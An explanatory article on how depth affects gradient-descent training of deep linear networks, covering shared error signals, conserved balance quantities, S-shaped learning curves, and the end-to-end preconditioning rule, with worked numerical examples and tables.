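# How depth amplifies a shared signal in linear models trained by gradient descent

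## What is a deep linear model, and why study one?

A deep linear model, or deep linear network, is a neural network without the nonlinear steps. An ordinary network alternates between multiplying its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers, called weights, and passing the result through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. A deep linear network only does the multiplications. Several matrix multiplications in a row are equivalent to one, so the network cannot compute anything that a single matrix could not, and it has little practical use. Researchers study it to see how adding layers affects training when the extra layers do not expand what the network can compute.

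### From one weight to a product of weights

The simplest linear model multiplies one input x by one weight w and uses wx as its prediction of a target y. Fitting it requires a loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions miss. The squared loss is half the average of (y − wx)² over the training examples. Scale the input so that x² averages 1, and write s for the average of xy, which measures how strongly the input and the target go together. Apart from a constant that does not depend on w, the loss is then

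L(w) = ½ (s − w)²

This is a parabola with its lowest point at w = s. Gradient descent, the standard training method, starts from some value of w and repeatedly moves it downhill by an amount proportional to the slope. The slope is −(s − w), so each step adds η(s − w) to the weight, where the learning rate η is a small positive number. If s = 2, η = 0.1 and the weight starts at 0, it moves to 0.2, then 0.38, then 0.542. The error, s − w, shrinks by a tenth at every step.

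We can now write the weight as a product, c = w₁w₂, and train both factors. The model predicts cx, and c is called the end-to-end weight. Since c can still take any value (for example, when w₁ = c and w₂ = 1), the model can represent the same functions as before. It is over-parameterised, meaning it has more parameters than it needs to represent them.

The loss, however, is now ½(s − w₁w₂)², a surface over two parameters whose minima form the curve w₁w₂ = s. When s = 1, the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give zero loss, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), gives a loss of ½. A convex function never rises above the straight line between two points on its graph, so this loss is not convex. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (Cohen and Razin, 2024) gives a short argument for non-convexity that covers any number of layers and almost any loss. When all the weights are zero, a small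 change to one layer leaves the product at zero, so the gradient there is zero. On a convex surface, any point with zero gradient is a global minimum. But the all-zero point is not a global minimum unless predicting zero minimizes the loss, so in all other cases the surface is not convex.

### From numbers to matrices

With many inputs and outputs, each weight becomes a matrix. The network maps an input vector x to

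W_N ⋯ W₂ W₁ x

and the product W = W_N ⋯ W₂ W₁ is its end-to-end matrix. The depth N counts the weight matrices. Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, use this convention and treat the ordinary linear model as the case N = 1, which is what "shallow model" means here. Other papers count differently. Many include the input and output as layers, so that a "three-layer" network has N = 2, and some call that same network shallow because it has only one hidden layer, that is, one set of intermediate values between input and output.

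The width of a hidden layer is the number of values in it. The factored model can represent the same matrices as the shallow one only if its hidden layers are wide enough. *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (2019) states that a linear network can represent exactly those matrices whose rank is at most the smallest width in the network, input and output included. (The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output.) A network with 1,000 inputs and 10 outputs can therefore represent every matrix the shallow model can if each hidden layer has at least 10 units, because one layer can apply the matrix while the others copy their input. With a hidden layer of three units, the same network could produce only matrices of rank three or less, and a comparison with the shallow model would no longer be fair.

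The factors are never unique. Multiplying the first layer's output by any invertible matrix P and the second layer's input by its inverse changes both layers but leaves W the same. In *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Wendin and Altafini (2025) show that, for least squares with enough data, the deep problem therefore has infinitely many solutions, none of them isolated, which all compute the same function as the shallow problem's single solution.

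Kawaguchi (2016) proved in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* that, although the squared loss of a deep linear model is non-convex, every local minimum is global at every depth and width. Gradient descent therefore has no poor local minimum to get trapped in. Every other flat point is a saddle, from which some direction leads downhill. Gradient descent can still be slow to leave a saddle, and the saddle at zero gets flatter with depth. Near zero, the loss of the one-input model is about ½s² − s·w₁w₂ for two layers and ½s² − s·w₁w₂w₃ for three. Setting every weight to 0.1 lowers the loss by about 0.01s with two layers and 0.001s with three.

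### One error for every layer

The chain rule of calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. For the one-input model with N layers and end-to-end weight c = w₁w₂⋯w_N, the downhill direction for layer j is

−∂L/∂w_j = (s − c) × (the product of all the other weights)

The first factor, (s − c), is the same for every layer and is called the *shared signal*. Only the multiplier differs between layers. Suppose three layers have weights 0.5, 1 and 2, so that c = 1, and suppose s = 3. The shared signal is then 2. The multipliers are 1 × 2 = 2 for the first layer, 0.5 × 2 = 1 for the second and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the third, so gradient descent changes the three weights at rates of 4, 2 and 1. The smallest weight changes fastest because the product of the other two weights is largest. Whatever the signs of the weights, a small gradient descent step on any one layer alone moves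 c towards s, or leaves c unchanged if the other weights multiply to zero.

Matrices obey the same rule, except that order matters. For the squared loss, with inputs scaled as described below,

−∂L/∂W_j = (W_N ⋯ W_{j+1})ᵀ (Σ − W) (W_{j−1} ⋯ W₁)ᵀ

where ᵀ denotes the transpose and Σ is the matrix of average products between outputs and inputs, the counterpart of s. The middle term is again one error common to all layers. The layers above j multiply it on one side and the layers below j on the other. The structure does not depend on the squared loss. In Cohen and Razin's more general version, the middle term is the downhill direction of whatever loss one has chosen, taken with respect to the end-to-end matrix.

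Most of the theory studies gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become very small. In this limit, training follows a differential equation in which every parameter moves downhill at a speed equal to the slope, and time t corresponds to the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. For the shallow model, the equation is dw/dt = s − w, and its solution starting from zero is w(t) = s(1 − e^(−t)). In the earlier example with s = 2, three steps of size 0.1 brought the weight to 0.542. Gradient flow gives 0.518 at t = 0.3, and thirty steps of size 0.01 give 0.521. The approximation improves as the steps shrink, but it misses the effects of large steps, such as overshooting the minimum.

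For two layers the flow is a pair of equations:

dw₁/dt = w₂ (s − w₁w₂)  and  dw₂/dt = w₁ (s − w₁w₂)

The model is linear in its input, but the equations for its weights are nonlinear because the weights multiply one another. How fast each weight changes depends on the other.

### Two features, two modes

The singular value decomposition often reduces a linear network with many inputs and outputs to several separate products of numbers, each easier to follow than the whole network.

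Suppose we want to predict a plant's height and leaf area from the sun and water it gets, with all four quantities measured as deviations from their averages. Suppose also that the inputs are *whitened*, meaning that each has variance 1 and they are uncorrelated. Whitening is a common preparatory step that rescales and mixes the inputs until this holds. If height equals twice the sun plus the water, and leaf area equals the sun plus twice the water, then the input–output matrix Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2).

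The decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece, called a *mode*, links one input direction v to one output direction u with a *signal strength* s. This strength, also called a singular value, is never negative. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. In the plant example, sun and water rise together in the first mode. One extra unit of both adds 3 to the height and 3 to the leaf area, so s₁ = 3. In the second mode, sun rises as water falls. One more unit of sun and one less unit of water adds 1 to the height and takes 1 from the leaf area, so s₂ = 1. Sun and water matter equally in this problem, but the first mode's signal strength is three times the second's.

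For each mode, the end-to-end weight c is the strength with which the network's matrix W currently maps v to u. The best W is Σ, so c has to reach 3 in the first mode and 1 in the second. In the shallow model, each mode follows dc/dt = s − c. Starting from zero, c covers 63% of the distance to its target by t = 1, regardless of the mode's strength.

In a deeper network, the modes separate just as cleanly if the layers are aligned. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) show in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* that this requires each layer's output directions to be the next layer's input directions, and the first layer's input directions and the last layer's output directions to match those of Σ. Each layer then contributes one number to each mode, c is the product of those numbers, and the mode behaves exactly like the one-input model above, with its own shared signal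 s − c. Randomly chosen weights are not aligned in this way, but Saxe and colleagues found in simulations that networks starting from small random weights came close to the same solutions.

In the plant example, suppose a two-layer network starts with both matrices equal to 0.1 times the identity matrix, which satisfies the requirement. Both modes begin at c = 0.01, and their shared signals are 2.99 and 0.99. On the first step, a shallow model at the same point would change its weights at those rates. In the two-layer network, the signals to each layer are multiplied by the size of the other layer, 0.1, so each layer changes at rates of 0.299 and 0.099.

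Without whitening, s still measures how strongly input and target correlate, but it is no longer the value that c must reach. If a single input has variance 4 and the target equals the input, then s is 4 but the best weight is 1. With several correlated inputs, the common error becomes Σ − WΣ_xx, where Σ_xx holds the correlations among the inputs, and the directions that diagonalise Σ may not diagonalise Σ_xx. Many exact solutions in this field therefore assume whitened inputs, although real data are seldom whitened.

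### Why researchers use the model

A deeper network may train faster than a shallow one because gradient descent works better on it or because it can represent a better function. Arora and colleagues chose linear networks to rule out the second explanation. The loss of a depth-N linear network equals the loss of the shallow model at W = W_N ⋯ W₁, so if the hidden layers are wide enough, any effect of added depth must come from training. When the data determine the best W, every depth that trains successfully ends at the same function, and depth can change only the path to it and the training time. When there are too few data and many matrices fit them perfectly, depth can also affect which one training finds.

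The other reason to study deep linear models is that they allow exact calculation. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares such solvable models to the harmonic oscillator in physics, a simple system that supplies intuition for complicated ones. It lists several behaviours of practical networks that also occur in deep linear ones, including loss surfaces dominated by saddles, abrupt transitions during training and a strong dependence on the starting weights. A model that is linear in its parameters would lose much of this behaviour. However, a deep linear network cannot fit a nonlinear function, so whatever nonlinear steps add to learning has to be studied in other models.

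Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, began with the usual reasons for finding linear networks uninteresting, including that all the layers collapse into one. They then proved that with one hidden layer the squared loss has a single minimum, up to equivalent factorisations, and that all its other critical points are saddles. Fukumizu (1998), in *Effect of Batch Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, solved an approximate form of the two-layer training equations and used the solution to explain why a network with surplus hidden units can get worse on new data late in training. In 2013, Saxe and colleagues introduced the separate modes and extended the analysis to any depth, concluding that depth slows learning modestly. In 2018, Arora and colleagues allowed other losses and found cases where depth speeds up learning. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025),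 in *Position*, named the common mechanism the "dynamical feedback principle", by which the size of each layer scales the rate at which the others change. They concede that some phenomena may need nonlinear steps, but argue that theorists should exhaust the layered linear models first.

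## How do two layers speed each other up?

Take the one-input model with two layers again, and write a and b for its weights, so that c = ab. Its gradient flow equations are then

da/dt = b(s − ab)  and  db/dt = a(s − ab)

Each weight multiplies the other's response to the shared signal, so growth in either one speeds up the other. The shallow model, dc/dt = s − c, lacks this feedback. Nam and colleagues point out that a weight's speed in that model depends only on its own distance from its target.

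Freezing one layer shows how much the feedback matters. Suppose s = 1 and both weights start at 0.0316, so their product c starts at 0.001. If b is frozen, then dc/dt = b²(s − c), which is a thousandth of the shallow model's speed. c takes about 690 units of time to get halfway to its target, by which point a has grown to 15.8 to make up for the small b. If both layers train, c gets halfway by t = 3.45, when each weight is 0.71.

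### A quantity that training leaves unchanged

To solve the equations, we need to know how a and b are related as they grow. Multiply the equation for da/dt by a and the equation for db/dt by b. Both right-hand sides become ab(s − ab), which means that a² and b² always change at the same speed. The difference

D = a² − b²

therefore keeps its starting value throughout training. On a graph with a and b as its axes, the weights move along a hyperbola until they meet the curve of minima, ab = s.

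Saxe and colleagues trace this constant to a symmetry of the loss. Doubling a and halving b leaves ab, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Gradient flow always moves at right angles to the directions in which the loss doesn't change, which keeps D constant. The argument doesn't rely on squared error, so D stays constant for any loss that depends on the two weights only through their product.

D also determines which of the infinitely many minima training reaches when both weights start positive. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) shows this for two scalar weights, and shows that D is their only independent conserved quantity. Wendin and Altafini give a formula for the final value of a, a² = ½(D + √(D² + 4s²)). With s = 1 and starting weights of 0.5 and 0.1, D is 0.24 and the weights end at 1.06 and 0.94. If they start equal, both end at √s.

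Adding and subtracting the two original equations gives another useful pair:

d(a + b)/dt = (s − c)(a + b)  and  d(a − b)/dt = −(s − c)(a − b)

As long as c is below its target, the sum of the weights grows and their difference shrinks. Two small positive weights therefore become nearly equal, relative to their size, as they grow. The weights do not need to start with the same sign. If a = 0.1 and b = −0.05, the sum is positive, so b rises through zero and both weights end up positive. Training fails only if a = −b at the start, because the sum then stays at zero and both weights shrink towards the saddle at the origin.

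These results hold exactly for gradient flow, but as Wendin and Altafini note, ordinary gradient descent preserves D only approximately. For two weights, a step with learning rate η multiplies D by 1 − η²(s − c)². With η = 0.1 and an error of 1, D shrinks by 1% per step. Steps of this size therefore make the layers slightly more equal, and layers that start equal stay equal.

### The S-shaped curve

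The product c changes at the speed b·da/dt + a·db/dt, which equals (a² + b²)(s − c). If the layers are equal, a² and b² are both equal to c, and the two equations reduce to one:

dc/dt = 2c(s − c)

This is the logistic equation, which biologists use to model a population that grows until it fills its habitat. The extra layer multiplies the shallow model's rate, dc/dt = s − c, by 2c. At the same value of c, then, c changes more slowly in the two-layer model than in the shallow one when c is below ½, and faster when c is above ½.

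The equation has a simple solution in terms of the ratio c/(s − c), the part of the target already learned divided by the part still missing. This ratio grows exponentially at the rate 2s. If c starts at c₀, then

c(t) = s / (1 + (s/c₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

The shallow model's curve, s(1 − e^(−t)), is steepest at the start and then flattens. The two-layer curve is S-shaped. While c is small, the error hardly changes, so c grows exponentially, doubling every 0.35/s units of time. The curve is steepest at c = s/2, where its speed is s²/2. After that, the remaining error shrinks at a rate that approaches 2s, compared with 1 for the shallow model.

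The early part of the S looks like a plateau in the loss. Wendin and Altafini show that the loss L satisfies dL/dt = −2(a² + b²)L, compared with dL/dt = −2L for the shallow model. With both weights at 0.0316, a² + b² is 0.002, so the loss initially falls by only 0.4% per unit of time.

The starting size c₀ and the signal strength s affect the curve differently. *The Optimization Trajectory of Two-Layer Linear Neural Networks* (2025) approximates the missing fraction of the target late in training as (s/c₀)e^(−2st), where c₀ appears only in the factor in front of the exponential and s also appears in the exponent. Nam (2024), in *Inductive Bias from Layerwise Structure and Backpropagation in Neural Networks*, separates the two effects by dividing training into an emergent time, in which c grows to a small fraction of its target, and a saturation time, in which it grows from there to within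 that same fraction of the target. The starting size affects only the emergent time, so making c₀ ten times smaller delays the whole curve by 1.15/s and leaves its shape almost unchanged.

Assuming equal layers is reasonable for small random starts. In a wide network, each layer contributes a list of random weights to a mode, and Saxe and colleagues point out that two such lists should have about the same overall magnitude. They also solved the equations for unequal a and b, and found that the learning time is still roughly proportional to 1/s when the imbalance is small. A large imbalance weakens the feedback.

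### One signal, worked through

Suppose the two-layer model starts at c = 0.001 with equal layers, the shallow model starts at 0, and both use the same learning rate. For s = 1, the ratio c/(s − c) starts at 1/999. It is 1/9 when c reaches 10% of the target, 1 at 50% and 9 at 90%, so it grows by factors of 111, 999 and 8,991. Dividing the logarithm of each factor by 2s gives the times in the table, which also shows a weaker and a stronger signal.

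| Model | 10% of target | 50% | 90% | From 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, any s | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 2.20 |
| Two layers, s = 0.25 | 6.64 | 11.03 | 15.43 | 8.79 |
| Two layers, s = 1 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 | 2.20 |
| Two layers, s = 4 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 1.31 | 0.55 |

The shallow model's times do not depend on s, because a larger target produces a proportionally larger error. In the two-layer model, the rise from 10% to 90% takes (ln 9)/s. At s = 1 this is as long as in the shallow model, so the two-layer model finishes later only because it takes longer to reach 10%. At s = 4 the rise is four times as fast. The two-layer model still reaches the halfway point later, but it overtakes the shallow model at about 68% of the target and reaches 90% well ahead.

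Ordinary gradient descent gives similar results. With s = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the two-layer model passes the three marks after 25, 36 and 47 steps, or t = 2.5, 3.6 and 4.7. The shallow model passes them after 1, 7 and 22 steps.

The closer to the target we stop training, the weaker the signal the two-layer model needs to finish first, because its error shrinks faster at the end. It needs s above about 6.3 to reach 50% of the target first, but only above about 2.1 to reach 90% first. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, start the product at a small value ε and stop when it is within ε of the target. The two-layer model then takes about (1/s)ln(s/ε) and the shallow model ln(s/ε), so they break even at s = 1. In the example above, where s = 1, both models reach 99.9% of the target at t = 6.91. If s is ½ or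 less, the two-layer model never catches up, since 2c stays below 1 all the way to the target.

A strong signal can come from a large target weight, which speeds up only the two-layer model, or from a large input variance, which speeds up both models equally. In the table, s = 4 means that c has to reach 4. In the earlier example of an input with variance 4, s is also 4 but c only has to reach 1. Using the solutions that Nam and colleagues give for inputs of any variance, the shallow model in that example reaches 90% at t = 0.58 and the two-layer model at t = 1.14. All these comparisons assume equal learning rates, and tuning the rate separately for each model could change which finishes first.

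### Cooperation and competition between modes

In a network with several inputs, outputs and hidden units, the numbers a and b become vectors. For each mode α, a_α contains the weights from the mode's input direction to each hidden unit, and b_α contains the weights from each hidden unit to the mode's output direction. Their dot product, a_α·b_α, is the mode's end-to-end weight. The dot product a_α·b_γ between two different modes measures leakage, which is how strongly the input direction of mode α drives the output direction of mode γ. In a fully trained network with enough hidden units, all leakage is zero.

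For whitened inputs, Saxe and colleagues write the gradient flow as

da_α/dt = (s_α − a_α·b_α) b_α − Σ_{γ≠α} (a_α·b_γ) b_γ

with a matching equation, in which a and b trade places, for b_α. The part before the minus sign that precedes the sum is cooperative, and the sum itself is competitive.

The cooperative term acts like the feedback between two scalar weights, but on vectors. It pushes a_α along b_α, and b_α along a_α. If the two vectors already point the same way, they only grow longer. Otherwise they also turn towards each other. For example, suppose a mode has s = 3 and there are two hidden units, with a = (0.1, 0), b = (0, 0.1) and all other weights at zero. The vectors are at right angles, so the end-to-end weight is zero. After one gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.1, a is (0.1, 0.03) and b is (0.03, 0.1). The angle between them has dropped from 90 to 57 degrees, and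 the end-to-end weight has risen to 0.006. As with two scalar weights, the sum has grown and the difference has shrunk, but here the shrinking difference also brings the vectors' directions closer together.

The competitive term removes leakage by pushing a_α away from b_γ when the two overlap, and it stops acting only when they are at right angles. Its strength depends heavily on how far training has progressed. When every vector has length 0.1 and s = 3, the cooperative term has a size of about 0.3, and each other mode contributes at most 0.001 to the competition. While the weights are small, each mode therefore evolves almost as if it were alone.

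Competition becomes important once the network has learned a mode. In the plant example, the sun-and-water mode has s = 3, so once balanced layers have learned it, its b has a squared length of 3. If the other mode, with s = 1, still has some weight along the same hidden direction, competition shrinks that weight at a rate of 3, while cooperation can increase it at a rate of at most 1. The weaker mode therefore has to grow along a different hidden direction, and with only one hidden unit there isn't one. Saxe and colleagues, building on Baldi and Hornik, show that when there are fewer hidden units than modes, the only stable outcome is for the strongest modes to occupy all the available directions.

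If the layers start aligned, the vectors of different modes are at right angles from the beginning, so all the competitive terms are zero. With small random starting weights, the modes compete. Saxe and colleagues simulated a linear network with 32 hidden units that learned to associate 32 input patterns with 1,000 output features each. Competition caused learning to happen somewhat later than the S-shaped formula predicts.

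### What "rich get richer" means

Nam and colleagues describe the feedback between layers of similar size as "rich-get-richer (poor-get-poorer)". When a mode has larger weights in one layer, its weights in the other change faster, which then speeds up change in the first. A mode with small weights in both layers changes slowly. "Poorer" is an exaggeration if both weights are positive and c is below its target, because the small weights still grow.

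As in the earlier three-layer example, the smaller weight changes faster, and growth in the larger weight helps it catch up. In the example that started at 0.5 and 0.1, the larger weight was initially five times the smaller, but by the end of training it was only 13% larger.

The size of the weights affects how fast they change, and the sign of the error determines whether their product rises or falls. When the product is above the target, the same feedback makes larger weights shrink faster. For example, if the target s is 1 and both weights are 2, their product c is 4, and each weight shrinks at a speed of 6. If both weights were 1.5, each would shrink at a speed of only 1.9.

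Growth slows as the product c approaches its target s. Wendin and Altafini point out that the two factors in the logistic equation work against each other near the target. As c rises, the layers multiply the shared signal by more, but the signal gets smaller. For s = 1, c grows by 0.002 per unit of time when c = 0.001, by 0.5 when c = 0.5, and by 0.02 when c = 0.99. Relative to its own size, c grows fastest at the start, at a rate of almost 2 per unit of time. This rate falls to 1 by c = 0.5 and to 0.02 by c = 0.99. The layers are then close to their final size and would greatly amplify any new error, but almost no error remains.

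## How does adding more layers change each update?

When two scalar layers are equal, their product c follows the equation dc/dt = 2c(s − c), which doesn't contain the separate weights. Arora and colleagues proved that the end-to-end matrix W of a linear network also follows an equation of this kind, at any depth and for almost any loss, provided that the layers start out balanced. In this equation, depth rescales the step that a shallow model would take from the same W by different amounts in different directions.

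The condition on the initial weights is needed because W alone does not determine how W will change. Consider a two-layer model with two inputs, one hidden unit and one output, where the first layer is a vector w₁, the second is a number w₂, and W = w₂w₁. Suppose that W = (0.5, 0) and that the negative gradient of the loss with respect to W is (1, 1). If w₁ = (0.5, 0) and w₂ = 1, gradient flow changes W at the rate (1.25, 1). If w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = 0.5, the rate is (1.25, 0.25). The two networks compute the same function, but the second changes its weight on the second input only a quarter as fast.

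### Balanced layers stay balanced

Two adjacent layers are balanced when

W_{j+1}ᵀ W_{j+1} = W_j W_jᵀ

This means that the two layers have the same nonzero singular values, and that the output directions of the lower layer are the input directions of the upper one. Two scalar weights are therefore equal in size, and in the example above, w₂² equals the squared length of w₁.

Gradient flow preserves this condition. Write G for the error term that all the layers share, the downhill direction of the loss with respect to W. The equation for each layer is then

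dW_j/dt = (W_N ⋯ W_{j+1})ᵀ G (W_{j−1} ⋯ W₁)ᵀ

Multiply this equation on the right by W_jᵀ, and multiply the next layer's equation on the left by W_{j+1}ᵀ. Both right-hand sides become (W_N ⋯ W_{j+1})ᵀ G (W_j ⋯ W₁)ᵀ, so the left-hand sides are equal too:

W_{j+1}ᵀ (dW_{j+1}/dt) = (dW_j/dt) W_jᵀ

Adding the transpose to each side turns the left into the rate of change of W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} and the right into that of W_jW_jᵀ. The difference between these two matrices therefore never changes, just as D = a² − b² never changes for two scalar weights. Layers that start balanced, with a difference of zero, stay balanced. Arora and colleagues show that they also stay balanced under weight decay, which steadily shrinks every weight.

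### An equation for W alone

By the product rule of calculus, the rate of change of W is a sum with one term for each layer:

dW/dt = Σ_j (W_N ⋯ W_{j+1})(W_N ⋯ W_{j+1})ᵀ G (W_{j−1} ⋯ W₁)ᵀ(W_{j−1} ⋯ W₁)

The other layers appear twice in each term because they scale both the error signal that reaches layer j and the effect of a change in layer j on W.

Balance lets us write these products in terms of W. If every layer stretches a given direction by the same factor z, then all N layers together stretch it by z^N, which is a singular value σ of W. The N − j layers above layer j stretch it by σ^((N−j)/N), and multiplying their product by its own transpose squares that. The layers below work the same way. The result is the theorem of Arora and colleagues:

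dW/dt = Σ_{j=1}^{N} (WWᵀ)^((N−j)/N) G (WᵀW)^((j−1)/N)

A fractional power of such a matrix keeps its directions and raises its eigenvalues, here the values σ², to that power. At depth 1 both powers are zero and the rule reduces to dW/dt = G. At depth 2 it is

dW/dt = (WWᵀ)^(1/2) G + G (WᵀW)^(1/2)

*Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) notes that when the layers start unbalanced, it may be impossible to write an equation for W without tracking the individual layers. In *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks* (2025), Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval showed that W still has its own equation if the difference between W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} and W_jW_jᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix for each pair of adjacent layers. Two scalar weights always satisfy this condition. Their product c follows dc/dt = √(D² + 4c²)(s − c), where D is the difference between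 their squares, and this becomes 2c(s − c) when D = 0. Marcotte and colleagues also proved that the condition is necessary for two matrix layers of full rank with a hidden layer no wider than the larger of the input and output.

### Which directions the rule enlarges

A preconditioner is a matrix that multiplies the gradient before each step. It usually corrects for a badly shaped loss surface. In a long, narrow valley, the slope across the valley is much steeper than the slope along it, so gradient descent has to take small steps to avoid bouncing between the sides. Newton's method uses the surface's curvature to build a preconditioner that shortens steps in the steep direction and lengthens them in the gentle one.

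Depth also acts as a preconditioner, but one that depends only on the current W and the number of layers. It takes no account of the curvature, so nothing guarantees that it improves the step. It cannot turn the step uphill, however, because none of its multipliers is negative. For a change in W that links input direction v_q to output direction u_r, where both are singular directions of W, the multiplier is

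Σ_{j=1}^{N} σ_r^(2(N−j)/N) σ_q^(2(j−1)/N)

At depth 2, the multiplier is σ_r + σ_q. When the two directions belong to the same mode of W, the multiplier at depth N is Nσ^(2−2/N), so modes that are already strong in W get the largest steps.

In the plant example, suppose a balanced two-layer network has brought the sun-and-water mode to 2, with a target of 3, and the other mode to 0.1, with a target of 1. The errors are 1 and 0.9, so a shallow model would change the two modes at almost the same rate. The two-layer network multiplies these errors by 4 and 0.2, so the first mode grows at a rate of 4, about 22 times as fast as the second, which grows at a rate of 0.18.

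If W uses neither the input direction nor the output direction, the multiplier is zero at every depth above 1, so a balanced network cannot learn a mode linking them. *The geometry of the deep linear network* (Menon, 2024) expresses this as a conservation law, under which gradient flow from a balanced start never changes the rank of W. If W uses only one of the two directions, one term of the sum is still nonzero and the network can learn the link.

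### The formula for a single output

With one output, W is a row of numbers with a length ‖W‖ and a direction, and the rule simplifies to

dW/dt = ‖W‖^(2−2/N) [G + (N − 1) × (the component of G along W)]

The rule multiplies the component of G at right angles to W by ‖W‖^(2−2/N), and the component along W by N times as much.

With W = (0.5, 0) and G = (1, 1) again, the first number in G is the component along W and the second is the component perpendicular to it. At depth 2 the common factor is 0.5, so W changes at the rate (1.0, 0.5). At depth 3 the factor is 0.5^(4/3), or about 0.40, and the rate is (1.19, 0.40). The table also shows the result for a shorter and a longer W.

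| Depth | W = (0.1, 0) | W = (0.5, 0) | W = (2, 0) | Along W : across W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 : 1 |
| 2 | (0.20, 0.10) | (1.0, 0.5) | (4.0, 2.0) | 2 : 1 |
| 3 | (0.14, 0.05) | (1.19, 0.40) | (7.56, 2.52) | 3 : 1 |

The length of W changes the overall speed, but the ratio between the two components depends only on depth.

The factor N is easiest to understand in a network with one unit in each hidden layer. The first layer is a vector and the other N − 1 layers are numbers, so only the first can change the direction of W. All N layers contribute equally to a change in its length. For W = (0.5, 0) at depth 2, the balanced layers are w₁ = (0.707, 0) and w₂ = 0.707. The first layer contributes (0.5, 0.5) to the rate of change and the second contributes (0.5, 0), which add up to (1.0, 0.5).

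The formula is approximate for a real step of gradient descent. With a learning rate of 0.1, the formula gives a new W of (0.600, 0.050), while updating the two layers separately and then multiplying them gives (0.605, 0.055). The gap of 0.005 in each number shrinks in proportion to the square of the learning rate.

The formula also treats the layers as balanced, but random layers are never exactly balanced. *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, 2026) shows that the resulting error, relative to the common factor ‖W‖^(2−2/N), is at most proportional to ε/‖W‖^(2/N), where ε measures the largest imbalance between adjacent layers. Gradient flow keeps ε fixed, so the formula becomes more accurate as W grows.

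### The scalar law for any depth

With one input as well as one output, every change in W is along W, and G is s − c. For positive c, the formula becomes

dc/dt = N c^(2−2/N) (s − c)

We can also derive dc/dt from the equation for a single weight. Wendin and Altafini show that if all N weights have the same positive value z, then each follows dz/dt = z^(N−1)(s − z^N). Since c = z^N, the chain rule gives dc/dt = Nz^(N−1) · dz/dt = Nz^(2N−2)(s − c). Substituting c^(2−2/N) for z^(2N−2) gives dc/dt = Nc^(2−2/N)(s − c), which reduces to the equations for the shallow and two-layer models when N is 1 and 2.

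The exponent in the multiplier N c^(2−2/N) is 0 at depth 1, 1 at depth 2 and 4/3 at depth 3, and it approaches 2 as layers are added. When c = 1, the multiplier is N. When c = 0.01, it is 1 for one layer, 0.02 for two, 0.0065 for three and 0.004 for four. Each extra layer therefore slows updates to a small weight and speeds up updates to a large one.

In an aligned network, each mode obeys this law separately. For balanced networks, Cohen and Razin prove a more general version that doesn't require the directions of W to match those of the data. Each singular value σ of W changes at a rate of Nσ^(2−2/N) times the downhill slope of the loss along its mode, and the modes can rotate as their strengths change.

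### How far the comparison with momentum holds

Arora and colleagues interpret the single-output formula as a combination of momentum and an adaptive learning rate, two standard techniques for speeding up gradient descent. Momentum adds a fading sum of earlier steps to each new step, so movement in a consistent direction speeds up. An adaptive learning rate adjusts the step size during training. If training starts near zero, W is roughly the total movement so far. The factor ‖W‖^(2−2/N) then makes the steps larger as the model moves away from its start, and the extra weight on the component along W favours the direction the model has already moved.

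In a linear model with two layers and one hidden unit, each gradient descent step changes W, the product of the two layers' weights. To a good approximation, the step subtracts a multiple of the current gradient and a multiple of W itself. If the weights start near zero, W is a weighted sum of all the earlier gradients, so the multiple of W has the form of a momentum term with changing coefficients.

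The effect of depth differs from momentum in several ways. The most basic is that momentum requires a stored record of past steps, separate from the weights, while the update under the depth rule depends only on W and the gradient at W. Two balanced networks that reach the same W by different routes will therefore make the same updates to W from then on, whereas with momentum their next steps would usually differ.

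Momentum also keeps a model moving after the gradient has vanished or reversed, whereas the depth rule stops the model wherever the gradient is zero. The depth rule amplifies forward and backward movement along the model's established direction equally. If W = (0.5, 0) and G = (−1, 1), a two-layer model changes at the rate (−1.0, 0.5), so it moves backward along that direction twice as fast as it moves sideways.

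Finally, W represents past movement only if training started near zero. A balanced network that starts at W = (5, 0) enlarges changes along the first input from the first step, before W has moved. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence on position seems odd for an optimisation method, and they justify their interpretation by noting that training commonly starts with small weights.

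### Why the width of the hidden layers drops out

The theorem's result depends on the depth N but not on the widths of the hidden layers. In a balanced network with one output, each layer has a single nonzero singular value, ‖W‖^(1/N), so a hidden layer of 100 units passes its signal along one direction, just as a layer with one unit does. Adding depth can therefore require very few extra weights. A shallow model with 128 inputs and one output has 128 weights. Adding a second layer brings the total to 129 with one hidden unit, or 12,900 with 100. Under gradient flow, these two networks train identically to each other if they start balanced and with the same W.

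Arora and colleagues tested whether the rule holds and whether it is independent of width, using the ethanol task from a public data set called Gas Sensor Array Drift at Different Concentrations. The task has 2,565 examples, each with 128 features and one number to predict. They trained networks of depth 2 and 3 with gradient descent, and single-layer models with the single-output formula for the corresponding depth. They used both the squared loss and a loss based on the fourth power of the error. In each case, the training loss of the single-layer model closely followed that of the deep network, and hidden layers of 1 and 100 units gave similar curves. Every model used the same learning rate of 0.001, so these runs could not fairly show whether depth speeds up training.

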